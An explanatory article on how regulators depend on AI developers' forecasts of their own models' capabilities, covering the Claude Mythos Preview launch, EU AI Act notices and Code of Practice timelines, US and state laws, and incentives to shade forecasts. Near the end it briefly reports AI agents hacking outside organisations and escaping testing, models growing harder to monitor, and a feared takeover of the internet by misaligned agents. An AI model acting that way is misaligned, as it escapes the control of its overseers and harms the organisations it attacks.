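# Regulators' dependence on AI developers' forecasts of their own systems' capabilities

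## What a capability forecast is and why regulators get it from developers

A capability forecast is a dated statement, ideally with a probability, of what a future AI model will be able to do. Governments want such forecasts because laws, safeguards and specialist staff take months or years to put in place, and models improve faster than that. Most of the information that goes into a forecast is held by developers, the few companies that train frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time). Regulators therefore usually have to ask the company building a model what it will be able to do, and that company has a stake in the answer.

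The launch of Claude Mythos Preview is a fairly well documented example. On 7 April 2026, the developer Anthropic announced the model but withheld it from general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks, says the company did this because Mythos could, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 organisations got access so that they could look for flaws in their own software.

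The US government seems to have learned what it knew about Mythos before its release mainly from Anthropic. Nextgov's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) cites a company official who said Anthropic had briefed senior officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before any external release. The briefings included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The Miami Herald carried the same account, also from an unnamed company official, so the two reports may well share one source. About a week before the launch, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent discussed AI safety by phone with the heads of the large AI companies, according to heise's *US government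 met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026) describes what was apparently the same call and reports that a White House briefing prompted it.

Anthropic had known for longer. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very strong, so the company held a 24-hour internal safety review before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using it on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts that the public heard of it about two weeks before the announcement, when a misconfigured website accidentally exposed a draft blog post.

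It is less clear how much of this officials could check. Anthropic told Platformer that it had offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, but on launch day nobody outside could tell whether the government had accepted. The system card lists "government organizations" among the outside testers but doesn't name them in that passage. A week later, Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relayed a Politico report, which Reuters could not confirm, that CAISI was testing the model's hacking ability. By 21 April the National Security Agency was using Mythos, while CISA had been briefed on it but had no access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Politics made this worse because the White House had ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's products after a contract dispute with the Pentagon while also negotiating to get the model, as Axios'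 *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes.

The clearest public check by a government is the British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, Mythos also completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which the testers estimate would take a human 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-guarded one. This is good independent evidence, but it concerns an existing model that the testers could run.

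### Forecasts, evaluations and risk assessments

The hypothetical statement "There is a 40% chance that our next model crosses the biology threshold within 12 months" is a forecast because it gives the probability that a future event will happen by a set deadline.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do now. The British figure of 73% comes from one. In another, on biology, Anthropic asked people with doctorates to plan a catastrophic scenario with Mythos's help, and none produced a plan free of critical shortcomings. A risk assessment is a developer's reasoned judgement of how likely its models are to cause serious harm. Anthropic judged that, with its safeguards in place, the catastrophic risk from Mythos involving known chemical or biological weapons was "very low but not negligible".

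A model can cross a capability threshold while the assessed risk stays low because the developer has added safeguards. A regulator can also receive every test result and an honest risk assessment from a developer and still know very little about next year's model. In the Mythos card, Anthropic reported that its models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times faster than before, depending on where it placed the break between the two periods. The company wrote that it does not know whether that pace will continue with future models.

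The invented forecast is also hard to grade. Anthropic has two biology thresholds, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. The company finds it hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower one. It concedes that on "a very literal reading" of the higher one, Mythos and many other models already provide significant help to dangerous groups. It reads the wording more narrowly, concludes that Mythos does not pass, and expects to revise the text. A forecast about "the biology threshold" could therefore be true already or false for years, depending on which reading the forecaster chooses. An Anthropic executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision.

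A company that postpones its next model by six months also makes the event less likely to happen within the 12 months, whatever the model can do. And a forecast of 40% is compatible with either outcome, so a regulator can judge the forecaster only over a series of such forecasts.

### Compute and thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like it because the developer has to plan for it before the model exists, and because it leaves traces in chips, electricity and money. More of it still tends to produce a more capable model, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries. But it measures only what goes into training, and developers now also improve results by letting a finished model compute for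 longer on each task. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a challenge to rules that rely on training compute alone. Mythos, for example, kept getting further through the simulated attacks as the British testers raised its budget to their limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of words).

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP is a count of operations, unlike FLOP per second, which is a speed. The total for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed each one sustains and by the duration. An imaginary data centre with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ a second in all. It reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, a common legal marker for a frontier model, in about 29 days. An outsider who knows the chips and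 the dates can calculate this total, but can't learn from it what data the developer used or what its researchers have discovered since the last run.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards or legal duties begin. It is usually written as a condition, such as "if a model can meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer must tighten security and monitor use." Developers mostly write these conditions themselves. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and a comparison by Bengio and colleagues shows that the frameworks have little in common. OpenAI has tiers called "High" and "Critical", xAI sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks, and several others use their own risk levels. Few attach an explicit number to the risk, as aviation and nuclear power do. Two companies that each reported a 40% chance of crossing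 "the biology threshold" would therefore be forecasting different events. Thresholds also change over time. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped calling its thresholds "AI Safety Levels" and shifted the emphasis to overall judgements of risk.

### What the regulator is missing

Developers know things about their systems that outsiders do not, which Bengio and colleagues call information asymmetry. For example, developers know what data they used for training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure, but secrecy can also hide bad practice, like the use of unlicensed data. Outsiders cannot get around this by building their own copy, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and at the current rate of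 growth the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The same paper treats gaps in scientific understanding as a separate problem. The distinction matters for forecasts because developers themselves cannot always predict what a new model will do. Full disclosure would end the information asymmetry between developers and regulators but would not remove that uncertainty.

For a regulator trying to look ahead, the dependence has four parts, and a government can fix one without touching the others.

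A regulator may not know how large a developer's planned training runs are, when they will happen, or what new methods they will use. Companies used to publish some of this information, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that by 2024 they increasingly withheld even the amount of compute behind their flagship models. The paper also gives the main argument against demanding the figures, which is that each additional holder gives rivals or foreign governments another place to steal them from.

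A regulator may lack access to unreleased models. The US government has better access than the confusion over Mythos suggests. CAISI has tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release since 2024 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). That month it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But this access depends heavily on the developer's consent, including under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which sets up a voluntary process. In September Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites a Financial Times story.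 The same institute had produced the best public check on Mythos Preview five months earlier.

A regulator may lack the expertise to interpret results. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributed this to the concentration of AI specialists in private companies. Axios reported that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by the time Mythos appeared. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a response from a Washington policy institute, O'Brien says that AI security specialists are in short supply across the federal government and that hiring is too slow for a crisis.

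Better staff would solve only part of this, because some of the evidence is hard for any outsider to weigh. Anthropic had to judge whether Mythos could dramatically speed up AI research. The model had beaten the top human thresholds on the company's automated research tasks, so those tasks could no longer rule this out. The company relied mostly on its own experience of working with the model and concluded that Mythos was not close to replacing its researchers. It admitted that the basis for this judgement is "inherently difficult" to make legible to others. It also attributed the recent jump in capability to advances by human researchers, which it could not describe publicly, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results for these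 successor models, partly because the results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software.

Finally, the regulator may lack a forecast of its own, though Britain has at least the beginnings of one. In November 2025 its AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over a year, the first rate gives slightly less than a threefold increase and the second almost sixfold. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and the institute could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

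A government that extrapolates from models it has tested will tend to miss this kind of jump. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the jump came from research advances that its own staff knew about and outsiders did not. A developer's advantage is probably greatest for a model already in training, because it can examine early versions. For the model after that, the developer's forecast is much closer to a guess, like everyone else's.

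### Models that never leave the company

Regulators have a harder time assessing a model that its developer uses only internally. A public release produces evidence whether or not the developer cooperates, because customers complain, researchers probe the model and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces no such evidence. A regulator cannot independently establish which internal models exist, let alone what they can do.

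Kwon and Casper also identify a circular problem in the law. A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under its rules before demanding documents. With internal models, the regulator often has no power to demand the facts that would establish this, such as training compute and capability, until it has shown that the rules apply. A power to request code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) does not help an official who does not know that there is anything to request. Where state laws require reports on internal use, the reports need only contain summaries, not the underlying test data.

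An internal model also keeps changing. Staff may retrain it on company code, connect it to new tools and give it wider permissions every week, with no launch date at which anyone has to reassess it. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and adjusts daily through February. By March it may be substantially more capable, though no single change was big enough to report. Companies also often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, so tests of the public version can understate the capabilities of the version staff use.

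Some proposals would give outsiders more information about models that companies use internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that an oversight body inside each company share targeted information with selected outsiders, and O'Brien wants the National Security Agency to consider internal models when it decides which systems the executive order covers. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that internal use is hard to separate from ordinary research, so a badly written rule would burden both. Anthropic volunteered its briefings on Mythos, but it was about to share the model with dozens of organisations and wanted their help in fixing the world's software. A company whose hidden model mainly gives it a lead over competitors has much less reason to brief the government.

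Internal models also matter for forecasting because companies use them to build the next ones. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos made them, on average, about four times as productive as working without AI. The company estimated that this less than doubled its overall rate of progress, since testing ideas still takes scarce computing power, and it noted that nobody had yet observed what Mythos would contribute to later models. An outsider forecasting Anthropic's next model would need to estimate that contribution, but the data for doing so are inside the company.

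## What the law makes developers tell regulators about future models

Few laws require AI developers to predict anything. Most reporting duties now in force concern existing models, and a regulator can, at least in principle, check these reports by running the model. Nobody can check a forecast this way until its date arrives, when it is too late to prepare.

The European Union comes closest to requiring forecasts. Developers there must announce very large training runs in advance, and those that have signed a voluntary code also promise to estimate when they will build a model more dangerous than any they have now. American states have no such requirements. Under a 2024 federal proposal, developers would have reported their training plans every quarter, but the proposal lost its legal basis before it could take effect.

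### Announcing a training run in Europe

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such abilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The notification duty, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, gives the developer two weeks to tell the Commission after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". In the second case, the notice is a kind of prediction.

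In guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) interprets the clause to mean that companies should estimate their total computing use before the main training run begins. They can do this because they set aside computing power before a large run and so know roughly how much they will use. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they have to keep tracking their actual and expected use in case the total later exceeds the threshold.

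How much warning this gives depends on when a company settles its plans. The imaginary data centre of the previous section, which needs about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, would pass 10²⁵ in just under three days. A developer that settled on such a run two months ahead would have to send the notice by about six weeks before the start. One that made its estimate the day before the run could wait until the run was nearly half finished.

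In a short notice, the company gives its estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how it arrived at the number. This figure is useful and more precise than what most developers now publish. But it is a forecast of an input, so the Commission still has to guess what the model will be able to do.

Two features of the rules limit how much regulators can learn from the notice. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large initial training run as part of the same model's life. Further training can therefore make a model much more capable without legally creating a new one, and so apparently without triggering a new notice. The threshold is also low enough that every frontier model now crosses it, so crossing it doesn't distinguish an ordinary successor from a jump like Mythos, although the reported figure might help a little.

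A developer can also dispute the systemic-risk label. Along with its notice, it may argue that despite the compute its model "does not or will not have high-impact capabilities". If the model is still in training, this argument is a capability forecast, and it is the only one the Act explicitly provides for. Only companies that benefit from a low forecast will make this argument. The Commission rejects arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated, and it can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so it does not have to accept a low forecast. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list shows which models have the label, but the Act does not require the Commission to publish their compute figures.

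### A date for the next tier

The real capability forecast comes from a code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory, in its safety chapter, to write a framework describing how it judges and limits the risks of its models. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), that framework must include a set of dates.

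The dates refer to systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk that each company defines for its models. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be beyond the model's present level. For every risk with tiers, the signatory estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. On a plain reading, this would include a model that only the company's own staff use, because the estimate concerns when the company will have the model, not when it will sell it. That would cover part of the gap around internal models.

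The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and the company must include a justification that states its assumptions and uncertainties. A company whose best model is at tier 2 for cyberattacks could write that it expects tier 3 "in six to thirty months", or that the chance of reaching it is 20% by next June and 60% by the end of next year. Both would satisfy the wording, but only the probabilities would let the regulator work out, after several such forecasts, whether the company tends to be too early, too late or overconfident.

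The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, can receive the dates before training begins. A signatory must complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting that model on the market. It must then give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A new signatory that gave notice six weeks before a training run would thus have to finish its framework two weeks before the run, and the Office would have the dates about a week before training began.

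Keeping the dates current is harder. Signatories promise to keep the framework up to date, but they need only review it every 12 months, or sooner if they have grounds to think it no longer suffices. At the pace that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, cyber capabilities would grow almost sixfold between annual reviews.

The Code also requires a shorter-range outlook. Before releasing a model, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, part of which covers the next six months. The company describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model further, including with the help of other AI systems, and how the abilities and behaviour of future versions and more advanced models may differ. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report at least every six months. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the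 company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime. The interim version need not contain the six-month outlook, so the Office may first read about the next model three weeks after the current one is released.

Measure 7.5, which covers changes in the general landscape of risk, is potentially more valuable. Its examples of what a company should report include scaling laws (regularities in how a model improves as its developer adds compute or data) that point to new ways of improving models, and new designs that greatly improve efficiency. The measure seems to be meant for information like the undisclosed research advances behind Mythos. An official who knew of those advances could have adjusted a trend line that was about to stop predicting accurately. But the measure covers only what is relevant to managing systemic risk, and the company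 initially decides what that includes.

### What happens to a forecast after a company files it

If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable, the Code requires it to act before proceeding, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting the release. A company that forecasts an early date for the next tier therefore faces the burden of such measures sooner, which gives it some reason to report a later date than it expects.

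The Code does recognise that assessments can be wrong. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This is the nearest thing in the Code to a track record, but it covers only assessments of risk, and the company judges their accuracy itself. The periodic review of a framework covers whether its processes are adequate and whether the company has followed them. The review need not compare the dates forecast last year with what then happened.

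The AI Office could make that comparison on its own. Each framework update carries a date, a version number and a log of changes, so after two or three years the Office should have a series of estimates from every signatory. It would also have to check for changes in the tiers, because if a company redefines tier 3, its old forecast was based on a different definition.

Another clause makes it harder to hold companies to their estimates. The preamble to the safety chapter states that information about future developments and business activities "will be understood as subject to change". This is fair in one way, since a company that postpones a model for six months has not lied about its date. If regulators treated every change of plan as a false statement, companies would soon put only very wide ranges in their frameworks. But the clause also protects a company that never believed its estimate.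 To tell the two cases apart, the Office would need to know what the company's staff expected when it gave the estimate.

### What companies have published, and the idea of pooling

The public may never see these dates. A signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave sensitive commercial information out of the summary, and the date when it expects a much stronger model is highly sensitive.

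OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. It also covers model reporting and advice from outside experts, but has no main heading for a timeline. OpenAI says the document describes how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", including the EU Code and California's law. The missing heading is weak evidence about what the AI Office has received, because the Office's copy has to be complete and the public one does not. Anthropic has also published a compliance framework, but to meet California's law, which does not require dates.

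The clearest public example of how a developer might answer comes from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Its sample framework for developers has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", and the overview lists "Estimates when we may reach higher risk tiers" among the things a framework does. In a revised version (2025), METR marked which parts of such a framework derive from the EU Code and which from California's law. The sample shows that a developer can give the forecast its own section, next to the tiers it refers to, but it is a template and contains no company's actual expectations.

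Companies might be more willing to share real dates if nobody could tell whose they were. The Code already allows a signatory to take account of "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". In March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office and signatories discuss how to implement the Code, considered pooling companies' forecasts anonymously. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to collect and combine predictions, took part in the discussion.

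Pooling forecasts would give the AI Office a picture of the whole industry without requiring any company to reveal its plans to competitors. That picture is arguably what a government needs when it decides how quickly to hire staff or strengthen its defences. But the companies would first have to agree on a common event to forecast, since each defines its own tiers. An anonymous pool would also hide which company is ahead, and combining forecasts does not remove a bias that all the companies share.

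Under the Code's present wording, a pooled estimate could not replace the individual ones, because a signatory may draw on joint forecasts but must still give a date for its own models. The Office could ask for both and check whether the individual dates are consistent with the pooled distribution. It would learn something important if, for example, five companies each told it "not before 2029" while their anonymous answers clustered in 2027.

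No decision appears to have followed so far. The taskforce met again on 17 July, and the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises talks on monitoring models after release, copyright and "marginal-risk" clauses, without mentioning pooled forecasts. The marginal-risk clauses do affect the dates, however, because they let a company consider going further with its own capabilities in response to a competitor's release of something potentially unsafe. The AI Office insisted that such clauses are for exceptional circumstances. If a company has one in its framework, its timeline depends partly on what its rivals do, and it would have to state that assumption to forecast honestly.

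### What the AI Office can do about a bad forecast

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information or access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm WSGR.

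The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in its account of the Office's new powers, and expects to use the formal powers where discussions are not enough. The Office soon used the mildest of these, the formal request for information. It sent developers the first requests on 24 August, the lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be its best source on what a company actually expects from its next model.

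A developer that gives incomplete or misleading information in reply to one of these formal requests faces a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The penalty for a dishonest timeline is less clear when the timeline appears in a framework submitted under the Code, because that is not a reply to a formal request. The Office could remove most of the doubt by formally requesting both the estimate and the internal planning documents behind it. A company that gave the Office a later date than it gave its own board would then risk a fine.

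So far the Commission's known questions have been about events that have already happened. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Those doubts matter particularly for future models, since a model in testing often has not been released yet. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission had sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about a reported trend of new frontier models becoming harder to monitor.

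An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes in the same issue, argues that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify such claims, such as those about compute use and evaluation results. These are sensible places to start because the facts needed to check them already exist. Checking a company's timeline would mainly require keeping good records of its forecasts and waiting to see whether they were right.

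### The American plan for quarterly reports

The United States once planned a broader reporting requirement than the European notice. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful AI models. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to collect it on a regular schedule.

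Under the proposal, a company would have had to report every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. Companies that owned or were acquiring very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The bureau would then have sent each company questions on topics such as its training activities, the security of its model weights and the results of its safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

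This was again mostly a forecast of inputs, with a threshold ten times higher than Europe's. But because companies would have reported repeatedly, a run planned five months ahead would normally have appeared in at least one report before it happened and in another afterward. Within a couple of years the bureau would have known which companies' plans tended to slip, and by how much. The European notice comes only once per model, so it offers much less chance to build such a record.

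President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. The federal government has no equivalent today, and under Executive Order 14409 companies take part in government testing voluntarily.

### Trust and verification in the states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The state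 exempts these summaries from its public records law.

Nothing in this list is a forecast. The law's definition of a developer includes a company that intends to use enough compute to qualify, but no company has to tell California what it intends. A quarterly summary about internal models may well be the earliest official news of an unreleased system, but it covers a system that already exists.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

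The good-faith exception is probably the right rule for forecasts. If a company writes that it does not expect a model to be able to design new pathogens before 2028, and its next model can do so in 2027, the company may simply have been wrong. Fining it for the error would discourage developers from making forecasts at all. But the exception means that winning a case would require evidence of what the company believed. The $1 million penalty is also small for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a single model, and it is far below the European maximum.

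*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a large analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is favourable to the law. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The law relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the reasons for it, and public bodies are supposed to verify their claims.

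The system for trusting what developers report is further along than the system for verifying it. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Expertise is evidently scarce on all sides. Since contributing to the report, one of its writers has moved to the California office that receives the summaries, another has moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

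SB 53 leaves part of the evidence dilemma unsolved, and better verification would not fix that. The dilemma is about timing, and the law produces evidence about models once they exist. It can shorten the delay between a new danger and the government's discovery of it, perhaps by a lot, but a state that needs a year to prepare for a capability would want to know about it a year ahead. California could require the frameworks to include the kind of dates the EU Code already calls for. This would add little work, since companies that have signed the Code have to write those estimates anyway.

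New York and Illinois have followed California's general approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. The deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies to incidents that have already happened.

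Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor who returns every year would be well placed to compare a company's earlier expectations with its current models, but Illinois does not require the company to record those expectations.

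### Proposals in Congress

Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. None of the main provisions it describes would require developers to forecast, though the proposals would change how much the government depends on developers' forecasts in other ways.

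Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That would give officials a finished model to examine and give the company a reason to cooperate, so officials would need forecasts less when deciding on release. They would need forecasts just as much for work that takes longer than an approval, such as protecting hospitals against a new kind of cyberattack. A rule tied to release also does little about a model that the company keeps for internal use.

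The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably see some of the early results that a developer bases its expectations on. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To apply such a limit in advance, officials would need an estimate of how capable the next model will be. If the developer supplied that estimate, it would have a reason to make it low, so the embedded evaluators would be important.

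Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace the British institute estimated, cyber capabilities would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

The table compares how the regimes treat forecasts. The EU has separate rows for the notice about compute, which the Act requires, and the timelines that signatories promise under the Code.

| Regime | Must a developer forecast? | Who receives it? | Does the public see it? | Does anyone check it? | Penalty for a false forecast |
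|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Yes, but only whether training compute will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | The Commission lists the models but need not publish the figures | The Commission can ask for evidence | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes: timelines to the next tier and a six-month outlook | AI Office | At most in a summary | The AI Office can, but nobody has to compare dates with outcomes | Same maximum for misleading replies to a formal request; less clear for the framework itself |
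| US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 (never in force) | Yes: large training runs planned within six months | Bureau of Industry and Security | No | The bureau would have sent follow-up questions | None, as the rule never took effect |
| California SB 53 | No | Nobody; the Office of Emergency Services gets summaries about existing internal models | No forecast to see; frameworks are public | No mandatory audit | Up to $1 million for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, with a good-faith exception |
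| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | Nobody | No forecast to see; frameworks are public | No mandatory audit | None specific to forecasts; general fines up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | No | Nobody | No forecast to see | Independent auditors from 2028, but with no forecast to check | None specific to forecasts |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Not among the main provisions | A new Commerce Department regulator would oversee developers | No forecast to see | Government evaluations of models; evaluators inside companies under SAFE AI | None in force |

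## Theory: when an interested party's forecast can be believed

A company that signs the EU Code has some reason to report a later date for reaching its next risk tier than it expects. This is a form of shading, which means reporting a forecast that differs from one's real belief because the report has consequences. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually with lobbyists, consultants or company managers in mind. Their models are simple, but economists can use them to work out fairly exactly how much a listener can learn from an interested party and which rules would let the listener learn more.

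### Reasons to shade in both directions

A low forecast can postpone a developer's legal duties, and it reveals less to rivals. Liability is another reason to understate. If a model later causes harm, a document in which the company predicted the dangerous ability would greatly help the plaintiffs.

A developer can also gain from overstating its systems' future capabilities, because the promise of much stronger models attracts investors, customers and staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Forecasts of dangerous models can also persuade governments to write new rules, which the developer may then try to shape in its favour.

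A company that speaks to several audiences at once has a harder problem. *Module 4*, Jiang's (2025) lecture slides on corporate disclosure, describes a 1994 model by Gigler in which a manager wants investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news. The manager gives a range instead of a number, and the range should widen as the two aims conflict more.

AI developers' public forecasts probably tend to overstate their systems' capabilities to appeal to investors, while their confidential forecasts to regulators probably tend to understate them. An official who had both could learn something from the difference.

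### Amodei, Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Even the direction in which a particular forecast is biased is often unclear. This was one subject of a public argument in late 2026 between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and David Sacks, a science and technology adviser to President Trump who had been the White House's AI czar until March.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company and coordinated limits on the pace of progress.

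The botnet warning is a capability forecast of sorts. It has a date and a fairly concrete event, but no probability, and its "could" is compatible with almost any outcome. It also appeared in an essay calling for regulation, which may have influenced the forecast.

Sacks replied that the companies should slow down on their own. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability. He also doubts the danger. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic."

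David Sacks's main charge against Anthropic is regulatory capture, which usually means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. According to *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would remove competition from startups and from models that anyone can download.

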